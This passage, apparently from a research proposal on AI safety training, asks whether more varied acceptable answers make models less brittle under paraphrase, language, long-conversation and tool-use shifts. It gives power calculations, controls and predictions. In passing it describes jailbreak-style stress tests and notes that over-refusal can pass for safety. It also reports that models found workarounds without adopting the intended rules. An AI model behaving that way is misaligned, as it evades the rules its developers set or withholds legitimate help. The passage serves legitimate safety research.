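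Baines and colleagues then varied how much more the charter's choice cost. As the extra cost rose, the original model kept following the charter, while the model with 2% conflicting examples followed it less and less. A test at one price could not have shown this difference in sensitivity to cost, which is a good reason to grade each shift by severity.

A harder test used rules that never appeared in the final training examples. When those examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules, midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. In another setting, an invented version of the Python programming language, models solved more problems by finding workarounds, without adopting the rules that training had left out. Baines and colleagues warn against concluding that a model has learned a rule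 because it succeeds at a task. Similarly, a model could have a low rate of harmful responses because its replies are incoherent, so the proposed experiment should also count acceptable replies.

### Graded shifts and two scores

The table shows a mild and a severe form of each shift. Testing at least one level in between would show whether differences grow with severity.

| Shift | Mild | Severe |
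|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same request in other words | The request implied by a story |
| Language | Another widely spoken language | A language rare in the training data |
| Long conversation | The request after 5 harmless exchanges | The request in small steps over 50 exchanges |
| Tool use | The model drafts a harmful message | The model can also send it |
| Thinly covered harms | 2% of training requests | No training requests |

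Some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others, regardless of the training data. The laboratory could separate the effect of this difficulty from the effect of training coverage by changing which kinds are rare in each run, so that fraud, for example, is rare in some runs and common in others.

Experiments should pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one, such as a question about making a chemical explode with one about storing it safely. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests both sides of such pairs and notes that a higher refusal rate does not necessarily mean better safety. A model that refused everything would have a harmful-response rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%.

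The choice of judge can change the result. When Zhang and colleagues rescored their safety-trained Llama models, a safety classifier labeled 44.6% of replies unsafe in the stock-refusal version and 35.6% in the request-specific version, a gap of 9 points. A rubric that counted only usable harmful detail gave 23.5% and 20.8%, a gap of 2.7 points that chance alone could easily produce with 520 requests.

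A judge can also make equally safe models appear to differ in safety. If it wrongly flags 1% of stock refusals but 3% of refusals that discuss the request, the more varied model will look 2 percentage points less safe. People should therefore check a sample of replies from every level of λ, without knowing which level produced them.

### Separating diversity from coverage

At each level of λ, the laboratory would train some copies on a narrow set of requests and others on a broad set of the same size. The narrow set would contain a few kinds of harm, all in English and in single messages. The broad set would cover many kinds of harm, several languages and longer conversations. Suppose the most collapsed copies then gave harmful responses to 12% of shifted requests after narrow training and 5% after broad training. If the rates for the most varied copies were 8% and 5%, output diversity would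 protect a model only when its training requests were narrow, and a developer could get the same protection by broadening them. If the rates for the most varied copies were also 12% and 5%, diversity would have had no effect.

Researchers should report results separately for each kind of harm, because an average would hide uneven effects like those Feng and colleagues found with safety classifiers.

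### Three controls

One control would give the bonus to acceptable answers that say the same thing in different words. If copies trained this way resisted shifts just as well as those trained to vary in meaning, the resistance would not depend on variety in meaning. This could happen if spreading probability over many phrasings makes refusals harder to unlearn, as the theory of Huang and colleagues suggests.

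Another control would restore variety only at sampling time. Researchers would raise the sampling temperature for the least varied copies, or ask them for several answers at once, until their measured diversity matched that of the most varied copies. If these copies then performed as well as the most varied ones, developers would have a remedy that requires no retraining.

For the last control, the laboratory would collapse a varied copy by distillation. It would pick the copy's most typical acceptable answer to each training request and train the copy further on those answers alone. Distillation might itself change safety, so a second version should train for equally long on the varied copy's full range of answers. If the collapsed version is as safe under shift as the second one, variety may have helped during training, perhaps through wider exploration, but the finished model's safety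 does not depend on it.

### How many prompts, and how many runs

Suppose one copy gives harmful responses to 6% of shifted requests and another to 4%. The number of requests needed to tell two such rates apart is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 6% and 4%, the test requires about 1,860 requests for each copy. The requests must all be different, because ten samples of one request provide less information than one sample of each of ten requests.

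| Rates to tell apart | Requests per copy |
|---|---|
| 6% and 3% | 750 |
| 6% and 4% | 1,860 |
| 6% and 5% | 8,160 |
| 6% and 4%, with an imperfect judge | 3,580 |

The last row assumes that the judge misses 20% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. The measured rates would then be 6.7% and 5.1%, and this smaller gap nearly doubles the number of requests needed. Judges may well be this unreliable. On questions about engineering and cooking, the language model judge in Karouzos and colleagues' study matched people's choices in 62% to 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another.

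With 1,860 requests, the laboratory can show that one copy is less safe than another, but not yet that diversity is the reason, because two copies trained at the same λ with different random seeds will also differ. Since λ applies to a whole training run, the number of runs limits how strong the conclusion can be, however many requests each copy answers.

Barzdukas and colleagues give a reason to expect such differences. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, the trained model is a mixture of fixed strategies with weights $w_i$, and there is no KL penalty. If two strategies *i* and *j* both earn the highest reward *r*\*, and $\bar R$ is the current average reward, then

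$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j}=(w_i-w_j)(r^*-\bar R).$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever *i* starts ahead and the average is still below *r*\*, so training widens the lead of whichever strategy was more common at first. A small, random early preference can therefore decide whether a run ends up with a fragile strategy or a sound one. The optimum of KL-penalised training, by contrast, keeps equally good answers in their original proportions.

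*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with three seeds and measured a related quantity, how much the model's behaviour depends on the prompt template. The standard deviation across seeds was 2.4 points with ordinary SFT and 1.0 with the paper's own method. The next table shows how many runs per level would be needed to detect a 2-point difference if each copy answers 1,860 requests.

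| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per level |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 6 |
| 2 points | 18 |
| 2.4 points | 24 |

The main experiment needs 60 training runs before any controls, with six runs for each combination of five levels of λ and two sets of training requests. Using the same seeds at every level would reduce the noise somewhat, but resampling answers from a single trained model would not help. *SHARD* (2026) sampled one set of trained weights five times because retraining from several seeds was too expensive, and it states that this isolates sampling variance from training variance. Baines and colleagues also ran most of their conditions only once, though that matters less for a fall from 90% to 13% than it would for a difference of 2 points.

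Even 60 runs would test only one base model. A laboratory with money left over would learn more by repeating the two extreme levels of λ on a second base model than by adding more runs on the first. It should also repeat those two levels with another training method. When Baines and colleagues replaced supervised examples with reinforcement learning on a Gemma model that answered without written reasoning, the effect of midtraining fell from 34 points to 8.

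### Follow-up experiments

Researchers could reuse the trained copies in further tests with little extra work. In one, they would train every copy further on the same 10,000 ordinary instructions and test its safety at several points. The refusal-variety experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that varied copies should lose their safety more slowly. The copies would start with equal harmful-response rates, so unequal starting rates could not explain a difference at the end, though they might in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A harsher version would add a small share of conflicting examples, such as the 2% that overturned the charter.

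To test error detection, researchers would ask each copy factual questions, sample ten answers per question and compute their semantic entropy. They would then compare copies of equal accuracy on how well disagreement among the samples identified wrong answers. The most informative measure would be the share of wrong answers on which all ten samples agree.

Testing for correlated failure requires comparing copies trained at the same level of λ with different seeds. The questions should be hard, because copies that err independently will rarely both be wrong on easy ones. If each copy errs on 5% of questions, both will be wrong on only 0.25%, or about 5 questions in 1,860. If each errs on 30%, both will be wrong on 9%, or about 167 questions, which is enough to show whether collapsed copies share more errors than varied ones.

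### What each view predicts

The table sets out what the brittleness hypothesis and its two rivals predict for harmful responses to shifted requests.

| | Narrowing causes brittleness | Narrowing is what safety training is for | A common cause produces both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More diverse acceptable answers, all else equal | Fewer harmful responses, especially under severe shifts | No improvement, perhaps more harmful responses | No change |
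| Broader training requests | Varied copies remain safer than collapsed ones | Uniform refusal carries over to new kinds of request | Fewer harmful responses at every level of diversity |
| Varied copy collapsed by distillation | More harmful responses | The same or fewer | The same |
| More variety at sampling time only | Some improvement | More harmful responses | No improvement |
| **Result that would refute the view** | Diversity rises a lot and harmful responses do not fall, with a precise estimate | Harmful responses fall as diversity rises, without more over-refusal | Harmful responses change with diversity while data, reward and drift stay equal |

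The two rivals to the brittleness hypothesis share many of the predictions in the table. A flat result in the first row would count against the brittleness hypothesis but wouldn't help distinguish between the rivals, so the comparison of narrow and broad training requests would then matter most. If even the collapsed copies hold up well after narrow training, uniform refusal is robust in its own right. If all copies fail after narrow training but hold up after broad training, the common-cause view explains the results better.

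The brittleness hypothesis also covers undetected errors and correlated failures, so finding no difference in harmful responses would refute only that part of it. Ruling out a meaningful difference would also take many runs. With six runs per level and a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the 95% confidence interval for a difference is about ±1.4 points. Even if the measured difference were zero, diversity could still prevent a fifth of the harmful responses of a model that gives them 6% of the time. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 11 runs per level.
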